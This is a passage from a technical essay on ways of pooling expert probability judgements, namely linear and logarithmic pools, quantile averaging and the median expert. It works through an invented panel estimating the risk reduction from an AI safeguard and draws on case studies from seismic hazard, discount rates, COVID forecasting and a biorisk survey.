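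To see why, take the probability that an expert gave to values below the true one. For a calibrated expert, this number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The pool's number is the average of the two experts' numbers, so it is close to 0 only if both of theirs are, and likewise for 1. Here the experts' numbers are independent, so their average falls below 0.05 with a probability of 2 × 0.05², or 0.5%, and above 0.95 equally often. The true value therefore lies outside the pool's 90% range 1% of the time, rather than the 10% it should.

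Gneiting and Ranjan prove that this happens in general. A number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. The average of several such numbers has a smaller variance unless they are always equal, which would require the experts to give identical distributions. Hora showed in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated distributions is never calibrated, and the later theorem shows that the mixture is always too wide.

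Averaging probabilities of single events has a similar problem, as Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of occurring, and two experts each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. When both clues point to the event, each expert gives it a probability of 80%, so the pool's average is also 80%. The correct probability given both clues is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. Averaging doesn't account for the experts having separate evidence.

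The pool's extra width helps if experts are overconfident. Suppose both experts in the example with two parts give ranges half as wide as they should be. Each expert's 90% range contains the truth only 59% of the time, but the pool's 90% range contains it about 88% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why the linear pool has done well in practice. Morgan cites studies that found overconfidence, which makes the explanation plausible for expert panels.

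However, the correction is the right size only by luck, because it depends on how much the experts disagree, not on how overconfident they are. Experts who share a false assumption may give nearly the same narrow range, and the pool will then be just as narrow. If every expert's range is too wide, no choice of weights makes the pool narrow enough. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore study adjusted pools that reshape the combined distribution, and test them on daily temperatures at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and on stock returns. Both have long records of outcomes from which to estimate the adjustment needed, but no such record exists for estimating the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

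The cost test depends more on the mean than on the range, and this almost reverses the conclusions. If experts use their information correctly, as in the original example, their means are right on average over many questions, and so is the average of those means. The pool's excess width therefore doesn't harm a decision that depends only on the mean. With overconfident experts, the pool's range improves but its mean doesn't. In the example with halved ranges, the pooled mean is on average about 31% too low.

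### Earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants

Two large studies published in 1989 showed regulators how averages behave when experts differ by orders of magnitude. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US nuclear regulator, estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) covered most of the same sites. The hazard at a site is the annual probability that the ground will shake harder than a given level. Experts disagree about where earthquakes start and how shaking weakens with distance, so a study produces many estimates of this probability, and analysts report the mean and median of those estimates.

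Livermore questioned its experts individually. In its original work on ground motion, the experts each put weights on a set of models and had little contact with one another. At EPRI, the analysts themselves put weights on three models. Budnitz and colleagues report that the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly at most sites but their medians differed much less. In a 1997 review, the National Research Council adds that both studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order, with Livermore's means consistently higher. It attributes Livermore's high means to averaging numbers that span several orders of magnitude, which gives the largest the most influence.

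Critics put part of the blame on one person, identified only as expert 5. The US Department of Energy had changed its draft of a seismic standard, DOE (1992), to include this expert's Livermore results. A reviewer objected that the change raised the estimated peak ground acceleration by about 25% to 40%, and called Livermore's mean and 85th percentile outliers when they included expert 5. The comment is good evidence that one expert had a noticeable effect, but it doesn't establish how much of the gap between the Livermore and EPRI studies was due to expert 5. The reviewer opposed the change, and the comment concerns acceleration, whereas the dispute between the two studies was about annual probabilities.

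Budnitz and colleagues warn that, under equal weights, one expert's indefensibly high probability can "swamp out the impact of all the other experts", and say that this has happened in some studies. They add that even the outlying expert may not consider the result representative of the field. One of their examples is an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale would occur throughout the northwestern United States.

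Averaging explained only part of the gap. According to the National Research Council, later work at Livermore traced the gap to how the two teams had obtained their experts' judgements, and allowing for this reduced the differences in the means from orders of magnitude to small factors. Budnitz and colleagues, however, say that no completely satisfactory explanation emerged. If the National Research Council is right, the average magnified errors that better questioning could have prevented. The dispute led to a formal procedure for running expert panels.

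Budnitz and colleagues propose weighting an outlier by how common her view is in the whole field. An expert on a panel of five who would be alone in her view among a hundred colleagues might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. They would do this only if she is far from the rest of the panel and can't support her view with data or sound reasoning. Nothing in the invented panel indicates that C can't support hers. If C did get a weight of 1/100 and A and B shared the rest equally, the panel's mean would fall from 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, and C would still supply about 65% of it. Keith's objection to counting experts also applies to counting the whole field.

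Changes to A's unusually low estimate hardly affect the pooled mean, but removing her from the panel would raise it by half, because C's weight would go from a third to a half. The committee sees little need to reduce the weight of an expert with an unusually low estimate because such an estimate hardly affects the mean. This reasoning covers changes to the estimate, but not the effect of including the expert.

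## Multiplying densities: the logarithmic pool

In the linear pool, one high estimate can determine the panel's mean, while a very low one hardly affects it. The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' densities instead of averaging their probabilities, so high and low estimates have equal influence. For the invented panel, its mean is one-sixteenth of the linear pool's. Which pool makes better use of the experts' knowledge depends on why they disagree.

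### The formula

An expert's density fᵢ(x) is the height of her curve at the value x. De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2018), in *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions*, write the pool as

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂ × … × fₙ(x)^wₙ.

The weights add up to one, and the constant c rescales the product so that the total probability is one. With equal weights, the pool is the geometric mean of the densities at each point, rescaled by c.

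For a yes-or-no event, the same rule gives the geometric mean of the experts' odds. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) consider one expert who gives an event a probability of 0.1% and another who gives it 50%. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 32, a probability of about 3%. The linear pool gives 25%. Neyman and Roughgarden defend the lower figure on the assumption that both experts are calibrated. A calibrated expert needs strong evidence to go as low as 0.1%, while the other expert's 50% adds no evidence either way.

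Lognormal curves make the multiplication easy. Let y be the base-10 logarithm of the risk removed. Expert i's curve for y is normal with mean mᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, so its density is proportional to exp(−(y − mᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²). Multiplying the weighted densities adds their exponents, which gives

−½ Σ wᵢ(y − mᵢ)² / σᵢ².

This is still a quadratic in y, so the pool is also a normal curve. The quantity 1/σ² is called the precision. Collecting the terms in y² and y gives

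pooled precision = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ²

pooled mean of y = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ²)mᵢ / pooled precision.

An expert with a narrow range therefore has more influence than one with a wide range and the same weight.

### The panel with equal weights

Each panel member has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a precision of 4. With weights of one third, the pooled precision is also 4 and the standard deviation stays at 0.5. The centre is the plain average of −6, −5 and −3, which is −4.67. The pool's median is therefore 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, and its mean is 1.94 times that, or 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. A value of 1 in 1,000 lies (4.67 − 3) / 0.5 = 3.33 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of exceeding it is about 0.04%.

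| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% range | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 100,000 | 51% | 75% |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 9% |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.04% |

The logarithmic pool's median is twice the linear pool's, but its mean is a sixteenth as large, and it assigns roughly a four-hundredth as much probability to values above 1 in 1,000.

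The logarithmic pool's width doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If A, B and C had all given a median of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, the result would have been the same. The pool therefore leaves out the variance between the experts, which made up 86% of the total in the earlier calculation. Two of the three experts would also find the result very hard to believe, since A gives a 0.4% chance that the value is above the pool's median and C gives a 0.04% chance that it is below.

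In the logarithmic pool, errors of the same factor in either direction change the pooled mean by the same factor. If C agreed with A but mistakenly gave an answer 1,000 times too high, her mistake would multiply the pooled mean by 10, compared with 84 in the linear pool. But if A gave an answer 1,000 times too low, her mistake would divide the pooled mean by 10, while the linear pool's mean would fall by only about 0.1%. An analyst who worries more about missing a catastrophe than about overspending may decide that the lower sensitivity to high errors doesn't justify the greater sensitivity to low ones.

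An expert also loses influence by reporting more uncertainty. If C gave a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, her precision would fall from 4 to 1, and the pooled mean would fall from 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. By contrast, the same change multiplied the linear pool's mean by seven.

The choice of weights matters more when experts are far apart. De Carvalho and colleagues compared several ways of choosing weights for four experts whose mean estimates of a survival probability ran from 0.70 to 0.95. One method gave all the weight to a single expert and another gave nearly equal weights, yet the pooled distributions were similar. They expect such similarity only when opinions are not radically different. In the invented panel, where A and B share the weight not given to C, each extra ten percentage points of weight on C multiplies the pooled mean by 1.8.

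### New evidence and merged categories

Unlike the linear pool, the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian, which means that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter. In the earlier example, the experts said 10% and 50%, and a test result multiplied their odds by nine. The geometric mean of the starting odds, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, is 1 to 3. The test raises this to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the experts update first, their odds become 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the geometric mean is again 3 to 1. The order doesn't matter because the evidence multiplies each expert's density by the same factor, and since the weights sum to one, it multiplies the pooled density by that factor too.

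This consistency holds only if the weights stay fixed, as they do when the analyst sets them by convention. If the analyst instead revises them to 26.5% and 73.5% after the test, as in that example, the logarithmic pool of the updated answers is 83%, not 75%.

The rule also lacks the marginalisation property, so the answer can change when the analyst merges categories. In the earlier example, one expert gave probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% for a small, medium and large reduction in risk, and the other gave 10%, 40% and 50%. The geometric means, rescaled to add up to one, are 34%, 37% and 29%. If the analyst had asked only whether the reduction is large, the pooled probability of a large reduction would have been 25% instead of 29%.

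In the tail, the gap can be much wider. Suppose the analyst asks A, B and C only for the chance that the risk removed exceeds 1 in 1,000. Their answers are about one in a billion, 0.003% and 50%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.003%. Pooling the full distributions gave 0.04%, about 14 times as much. The linear pool gives 17% either way. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool should therefore pool the full distributions and read the tail from the result, since otherwise the answer depends partly on how the question is worded.

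### The veto

A product is zero if any of its factors is zero. So if one expert with a positive weight assigns zero density to a range of values, the pooled density there is also zero, however much density the other experts assign to it. The analyst may want this if the expert has proved that such values are impossible, but experts rarely have such a proof about a catastrophe.

An analyst can accidentally create a veto through the choice of curve. Suppose the software cuts off A's distribution at 1 in 10,000. A gave only a 0.003% chance to anything higher, so the cut lowers her mean by about 0.2%, and neither she nor the analyst is likely to notice. But it also removes the pool's 9% chance of a value above 1 in 10,000, which lowers the pool's mean by 37%.

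If the experts' curves end at both sides, as triangular distributions do, the pool may not exist. Suppose the analyst gives each panel member a curve that runs from a tenth of that member's median to ten times it. A's curve then ends at 1 in 100,000, while C's begins at 1 in 10,000. The product is zero everywhere, so no constant can rescale its total to one. De Carvalho and colleagues prove that the product never has an infinite total, but rescaling also requires the total to be greater than zero. Lognormal curves avoid the problem formally, but a density close to zero has almost the same effect as zero.

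### Independent evidence, shared evidence and rival models

Bayes' rule shows when multiplying is correct. Suppose the experts start from the same prior, their distribution before seeing any evidence, and each then sees different evidence that is independent of the others' once the true value is given. Each expert's density is proportional to the prior times the likelihood of her evidence, which is how probable that evidence would be at each possible value. Someone who had seen everything would multiply the prior by all the likelihoods:

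combined density ∝ prior × (f₁/prior) × (f₂/prior) × … × (fₙ/prior).

If the prior is flat, this is the product of the experts' densities. Each expert has a weight of one, so the weights sum to n. In the earlier example of two independent clues, both experts said 80%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 80%, but multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94%, which is correct.

Moving a pooled forecast further from the prior in this way is called extremising, and the direction of the move depends on the prior. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. The combined probability is 10% if they started from a prior of 50%, and 50% if they started from a prior of 10%.

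The analyst usually doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a rule that does well in the worst case, provided that each additional expert's information adds less than the last. They score a rule by how much it reduces squared error relative to the prior, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the experts' information would achieve. With three experts, picking one at random guarantees a score of 0.333, averaging their estimates guarantees 0.520, and multiplying the average's distance from a known prior by a fixed factor guarantees 0.596. The recommended factor approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. These results apply to averages of numerical estimates, so using the factor on log odds requires a further assumption.

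For rare events, the prior can matter more than the experts' judgments. An expert's probability that the safeguard will prevent a catastrophe next year is the mean of her distribution, and the geometric mean of the panel's three means is 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the analyst multiplies the distance between this figure and the prior by 1.73 on the log-odds scale. With a prior of 50%, the probability falls to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. With a prior of 10⁻⁶, it rises to 6.4 × 10⁻⁴. These results differ by a factor of about 25,000, and nobody has asked the panel for its prior.

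If the experts share evidence, multiplying their densities counts it several times. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) illustrates this with medical tests. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive result is ten times as likely in someone who has it, so one positive test raises the probability to about 1%. A second, independent positive test would raise it to about 9%. But if the second test repeats the first one's mistakes, the probability should stay at 1%. Experts who have all read the same few studies of laboratory novices are similar to a second test that repeats the first one's mistakes.

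When experts rely on rival models, the logarithmic pool can be overconfident even if its weights sum to one. It puts most of its probability between the experts' separate estimates, while the linear pool keeps its probability near them.

The spread of the panel's medians is evidence against multiplying. Suppose each median equals the true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, as the stated ranges imply. The squared distances of the medians from their average add up to 4.67, and dividing by 0.25 gives 18.7. Under these assumptions, that figure follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the chance of a value at least this large is exp(−18.7/2), or about 1 in 11,000. Shared evidence would pull the medians closer together and make such a spread even less likely. At least one expert's range is therefore almost certainly in the wrong place, and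 a pool with a standard deviation of 0.5 understates the uncertainty.

### The record on forecasting questions

Most of the empirical support comes from questions that resolve within months or years. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by over 1,300 experts. The formula averages the experts' log odds, then extremises the result (moves it further from 50%) using a single parameter. It beat several common methods. Even without extremising, which leaves the geometric mean of the odds, it did better than the mean or median probability.

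In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration* (Turner et al., 2014), the best of the simpler methods corrected each person's forecasts for systematic errors and then averaged them as log odds. It improved the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. Much of this gain may come from the correction, which requires a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

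Jaime Sevilla, a prominent advocate of the geometric mean of odds, recommends it as the default in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His reasons are that it performed best in the two large comparisons he knew of, is externally Bayesian and, in his opinion, handles extreme forecasts well. The comparisons were the geopolitical study and Simon M's analysis of 847 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the Metaculus analysis, the Brier score was 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.138 for the mean probability (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.116 and 0.122, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of pool.

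These results may show only that the crowds were underconfident. Averaging log odds usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, and Gneiting and Ranjan proved that the linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident. If the crowds were underconfident too, any method that moves the answer towards 0% or 100% will look good. The ranking of methods can also change as questions accumulate. Sevilla suggested the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves as a correction for Metaculus users' bias towards "yes", but withdrew the suggestion when that method no longer performed best in a later test.

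The evidence probably does not carry over to the safeguard. If the true yearly probability equals one pool's mean, using the other pool's mean increases the expected Brier score by the square of the difference between them, about 4 × 10⁻⁷. The gap in Brier scores on Metaculus was about 20,000 times as large. A method with an excellent record on ordinary questions can therefore be wrong by a factor of 16 about a rare event without any visible effect on its score. The panel's question also never resolves, because if a year passes without a catastrophe, nobody can tell whether the safeguard prevented one.

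### The argument over extreme forecasts

The appeal of the geometric mean is clearest when probabilities are very low. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the average is 5.05%. If the second expert lowers her answer to 0.01%, the average is still about 5%, even if she had a good reason for the change. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

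*Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that an extreme probability need not reflect better information. One expert gives every possible sequence of 20 coin flips the same probability, about 1 in a million. Another gives one particular sequence 10%. Only the second expert claims to know something unusual about the coin, even though her probability for that sequence is less extreme. The post adds that log odds have no limits, so one unreliable source can shift their average by any amount, and that decisions depend on probabilities rather than log odds.

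A commenter on the post responded with a simulation in which calibrated experts watch the same process but stop at different, unknown times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds did better in this simulation across a wide range of settings. The simulation started at 50%, where a more extreme forecast suggests more information. If a panel's shared starting point were 1 in 1,000,000, C's high estimate would be the extreme one, because it would be furthest from that starting point.

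The disagreement is partly about which errors matter. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) show in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest improvement over trusting a random expert when the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The linear pool does so when the score is quadratic, like the Brier score. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% can receive very different logarithmic scores but always receive nearly the same quadratic score.

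The cost test is closer to the quadratic score because it measures absolute differences, though it uses neither score. Lowering the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes nearly all of the expected benefit in dollars, so a further hundredfold fall removes very little more. This favours averaging probabilities, but only if C's estimate should get the weight it is given.

Sevilla advocates the geometric mean but accepts exceptions. He recommends the mean of probabilities for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and for badly calibrated outliers he suggests removing them or using the median. A reader asked him about estimates of extinction risk that spanned many orders of magnitude because they came from fitting different distributions to the same data. He favoured the mean, because he thought the possibility of a fat tail dominates the uncertainty, and would report the median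 beside it. If A and C are working from rival models, he would not apply the geometric mean to them.

### Discount rates: a precedent

In economics, a policy figure has already tripled because of how an analyst interpreted experts' disagreement. In 2001, Martin Weitzman published a survey in which 2,160 economists gave the interest rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of climate projects. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. He converted each rate into a discount factor, the present value of one dollar received in the future, and averaged the factors, as a linear pool would.

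Low rates dominate such an average over long periods. At 1% a year, a dollar due in 100 years is worth about 37 cents today, and at 7%, about a tenth of a cent. The average of these two values is 18 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, far below the average rate of 4%. In Weitzman's survey, the effective rate fell from 4% for next year to 2.41% for a century ahead and 1.27% for 400 years.

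Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, argue that the question Weitzman asked economists was ambiguous. Some may have given an ethical view of how much future generations matter. Asking more people doesn't reduce that kind of disagreement, and Weitzman's average is then defensible, though contentious. Others may have been forecasting future interest rates, which will eventually be observed. Errors in these forecasts partly cancel, so the relevant uncertainty is the standard error of the average forecast, which shrinks as the number of independent experts grows. If the errors are independent and normal, this is the same calculation as multiplying the experts' densities with a weight of one each.

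Because economists share evidence, Freeman and Groom also counted the survey as far fewer independent opinions, as few as 12. The effect on policy was still large. The damage from one more ton of carbon was worth $15.93 under Weitzman's method and $5.35 under the forecasting interpretation with 12 independent experts. The cost of decommissioning Britain's old nuclear plants changed less, from £45 billion to £37.6 billion, because more of it is due soon. Freeman and Groom don't decide which interpretation is right, because the survey didn't include a question about how the economists had reached their answers.

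Their forecasting interpretation gives a third figure for the invented panel. Suppose A, B and C were estimating the same quantity with independent errors, but their stated ranges were too narrow. The analyst could then ignore those ranges and estimate the size of the errors from the gaps between the medians. The sample standard deviation of −6, −5 and −3 is 1.53, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of 0.88 for their average. A lognormal curve with that width has the same median as the logarithmic pool but a mean of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, four times the logarithmic pool's and about a quarter of the linear pool's. This figure is rough because the mean is sensitive to the standard deviation, which is estimated from only three medians. It also depends on all three experts having answered the same question, which the analyst can check by asking them.

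## Averaging quantiles and reporting the median expert

Both pools need each expert's full distribution, but experts usually state only a few quantiles, and in large surveys often just one number. Many studies therefore average the experts' quantiles directly or report the median expert's answer, which is the middle one when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest.

### Averaging values instead of probabilities

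To average quantiles, the analyst takes the mean of the experts' 5th percentiles, the mean of their medians, the mean of their 95th percentiles, and so on for any other level. If expert i gives a probability of u to values up to Qᵢ(u), the combined value at that level is

Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u).

Each expert's distribution can be drawn as a curve, with values on the horizontal axis and cumulative probability on the vertical axis. The linear pool averages the curves' heights at each value, while quantile averaging averages their horizontal positions at each height. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces quantile averaging to work by a biologist called Vincent in the early 1900s. Quantile averaging is also the last step of the IDEA protocol, a structured procedure for questioning groups of experts.

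Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. To see why, suppose we draw a level u uniformly at random, then pick an expert at random and take her quantile at that level. The result is a draw from the linear pool. If we instead average all the experts' quantiles at level u, we get a draw from the quantile average. This leaves the overall mean unchanged but removes the variation that came from the choice of expert.

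Quantile averaging also preserves the shape of the experts' curves. If every expert gives a normal curve, the combined curve is also normal, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. The linear pool of two well-separated normal curves instead has two peaks. Fakoor and colleagues consider preserving the shape an advantage only if the normal shape is right. If the analyst chose the shape for convenience, as with the lognormal curves in the invented panel, the combined curve depends on the same untested assumption.

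### The answer depends on the scale

The panel's medians are 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and their plain average is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging their logarithms instead gives −4.67, which corresponds to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. All three curves have the same width, so both methods give a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 log10 units.

| | Linear pool | Quantile average, raw values | Quantile average, logarithms |
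|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Mean | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% range | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 85% | 9% |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 17% | 0.04% |
| Chance of exceeding 1 in 100 | 0.8% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

Averaging the quantiles of the raw values gives the same mean as the linear pool, so the mean depends just as heavily on C. So does the rest of the curve, which is almost exactly C's curve with every value divided by three. It gives a 0.1% chance to values below 1 in 100,000, although A gives them 98% and B gives them 50%. The linear pool gives them 49%, which at least reflects what A and B believe.

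If we average the logarithms of the quantiles, the result is identical to the logarithmic pool, but only because the three standard deviations are equal. If C's standard deviation were 1 instead of 0.5, the quantile average would have a standard deviation of 0.67 and its mean would rise to 7.0 × 10⁻⁵. The logarithmic pool's mean, as calculated earlier, would fall to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

Averaging the medians on another scale gives a different answer. An analyst could ask how many years the safeguard must operate, on average, to prevent one catastrophe. The experts' medians would then be 1,000,000, 100,000 and 1,000 years, with an average of 367,000. That is a risk reduction of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year, less than a hundredth of the result from averaging the raw values, although the experts' judgments are the same. The linear pool avoids this problem because "more than 1 in 1,000 a year" and "less than 1,000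 years" describe the same event, so they have the same probability.

The theorem about equal means holds only on the scale on which the analyst averages. When the analyst averages on the log scale, the quantile average and the linear pool have the same mean logarithm, −4.67, but their mean risk reductions differ by a factor of 16. Averaging raw values therefore suits an analyst who wants to preserve the experts' average expected loss, while averaging logarithms suits one who thinks experts tend to be wrong by a factor in either direction. If a study reports averaged quantiles for a quantity like this one without naming the scale, readers can't tell what the number means.

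### Whether the averaged range is too narrow

Roger Cooke, who developed the classical model, and several colleagues advise against averaging quantiles because they think it understates uncertainty. TU Delft's *3.5.1 Averaging quantiles*, a page from the course on his method, explains that the classical model combines experts' distributions instead. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke applied quantile averaging to data from 49 expert studies. It gave the most concentrated distributions of the methods he compared, but with reduced statistical accuracy, which is how well the stated probabilities match the frequencies of the true values. A test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate in 28 of the 49 studies, whereas a perfectly accurate method should fail in only two or three.

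In the earlier example, two experts each know one of two parts of an answer. If both are calibrated, averaging their quantiles on the log scale gives a 90% range that contains the truth 98% of the time, so the range is too wide by almost as much as the linear pool's. If the experts' ranges are half as wide as they should be, the averaged range contains the truth 76% of the time, compared with 88% for the linear pool and 59% for each expert alone. Cooke's objection is therefore strongest for overconfident experts, and the studies Morgan cites suggest experts are generally overconfident.

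Lichtendahl and colleagues reply that a forecast's shape matters as well as its width, so the quantile average may still be the better forecast even when the linear pool is overconfident. They tested both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the quantile average did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident.

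Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review other comparisons and find that neither method is consistently better. Two studies of electricity prices favoured averaging probabilities, a later one favoured averaging quantiles, and the methods did about equally well on wave heights. For an AI safeguard, Cooke's evidence is probably the most relevant because it comes from expert judgement in many fields. Economists who forecast growth every quarter, by contrast, regularly learn how wide their ranges should have been.

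Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths provided another large test. Research teams submitted 23 quantiles for each of the next four weeks, for the United States and each state, to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The Hub first averaged the quantiles, switched to the median in July 2020 and adopted a weighted quantile average in November 2021. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) compared methods on forecasts from 36 teams during the first months. The simple average did well where mortality was high, but where mortality was low or medium, more accurate forecasts came from the median and some trimmed averages, which drop a share of the most extreme values.

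Trimming can also correct for overconfidence. An analyst who thinks the ranges are too narrow drops some of the lowest upper bounds and some of the highest lower bounds, which widens the average range. This works with dozens of teams, but a panel of three has almost nothing to trim, since dropping the highest and lowest answers leaves only the middle one.

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise in which they draw a slanted line across the experts' cumulative curves and average the points where it crosses them. A horizontal line gives the quantile average and a vertical line gives the linear pool. Every angle gives the same mean on the chosen scale. If the experts' distributions have the same symmetrical, single-peaked shape and the same width, the variance grows as the line becomes steeper. The invented panel meets these conditions on the log scale, where the standard deviation would rise from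 0.5 for the quantile average to 1.34 for the linear pool. Taylor and Meng choose the angle by scoring past forecasts, but no record of past forecasts exists for the safeguard. Questions with known answers could replace that record, but only if the experts' errors on them resembled their errors about the safeguard.

### What the median expert leaves out

An analyst can take the median of whole distributions, as well as of single numbers, by taking the median of the experts' probabilities of exceeding each threshold. With an odd number of experts, taking the median of their values at each probability level gives the same curve, as Hora and colleagues showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). Using logarithms instead of raw values doesn't change the result either, because the experts stay in the same order. Hora and colleagues also found that, when experts are independent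 and calibrated, this method is better calibrated than the linear pool.

In the invented panel, the curves never cross and B's is always in the middle, so the combined distribution is B's. Its mean is 1.94 × 10⁻⁵, about one thirty-fourth of the linear pool's. C could raise her median from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 without changing the result. This protects the analyst from a clerical error or an expert who exaggerates to sway the result, but it also discards a warning from an expert who knows more than the others. If 24 of 46 experts give a catastrophe no chance and the other 22 give it 10%, the median is zero and the mean is 4.8%.

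The protection also depends on having enough experts. One expert can move the median only as far as the next answer, which is usually close in a large survey. In the panel, the next answer above B's is a hundred times higher, so if A or B switched to C's answer, the median would rise a hundredfold.

Each expert's median is worth asking for, whatever the analyst does with the answers. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) cites experiments in which people judged the median of a skewed sample fairly accurately but estimated its mean as too close to the median. For a quantity as skewed as the risk removed, an expert who states her mean directly may put it too low. It is safer to ask for quantiles and calculate the mean from a curve fitted to them.

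Song and colleagues also derive the combination of reported medians with the smallest worst-case error when the analyst knows only that the quantity lies between 0 and 1 and that each additional expert adds no more information than the last. With three experts, their rule gives one third of the weight to the average median and two thirds to the midpoint of the range, 0.5. For the panel, this would give an estimate that the safeguard lowers the annual probability of a catastrophe by 33 percentage points. The theorem may be useful for quantities that could plausibly lie anywhere in their range, but for a rare event the midpoint contributes far more to the result than the experts' medians do.

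### The 2025 biorisk survey

Williams and colleagues reported medians in their survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The respondents then gave new forecasts for thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities and for scenarios with measures to reduce the risk.

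| Scenario | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

Taking the median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but it doesn't correct an error that most respondents share. The superforecasters' medians for the capability scenarios were similar, but similar medians can all be wrong. The median respondent thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, and Williams and colleagues then found that existing models had already done so.

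The Forecasting Research Institute published the medians for the capability scenarios with 95% confidence intervals. These indicate how much a median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagree. With four times as many experts, the intervals would be about half as wide, but the disagreement could be just as large. In the later survey by Parry and colleagues, the quartiles around the same median of 0.3% differed by a factor of 200.

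The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% doesn't estimate the effect of any one safeguard, because it combines the effects of protection against jailbreaks, screening of DNA orders, and a rule that developers keep the weights of frontier models (the learned numbers that make a model work) private. How much each safeguard lowers the risk also depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose the model safeguards and the screening work independently, and each cuts the risk to 57% of its previous level. Whichever is added first lowers the risk from 1.25% to 0.71%, a fall of 0.54 percentage points, which is almost twice the 0.31 points that the other then removes.

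Some parts of the bundle may also reduce risk only slightly on their own. For example, protection against jailbreaks may achieve little without the rule on private weights, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its refusals. A company considering a single filter would have to ask the experts how much risk the filter removes given the measures already in place. It would also need the probability that AI reaches the assumed level of capability, since the 1.25% applies only if it does.

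### A difference of medians is not the median difference

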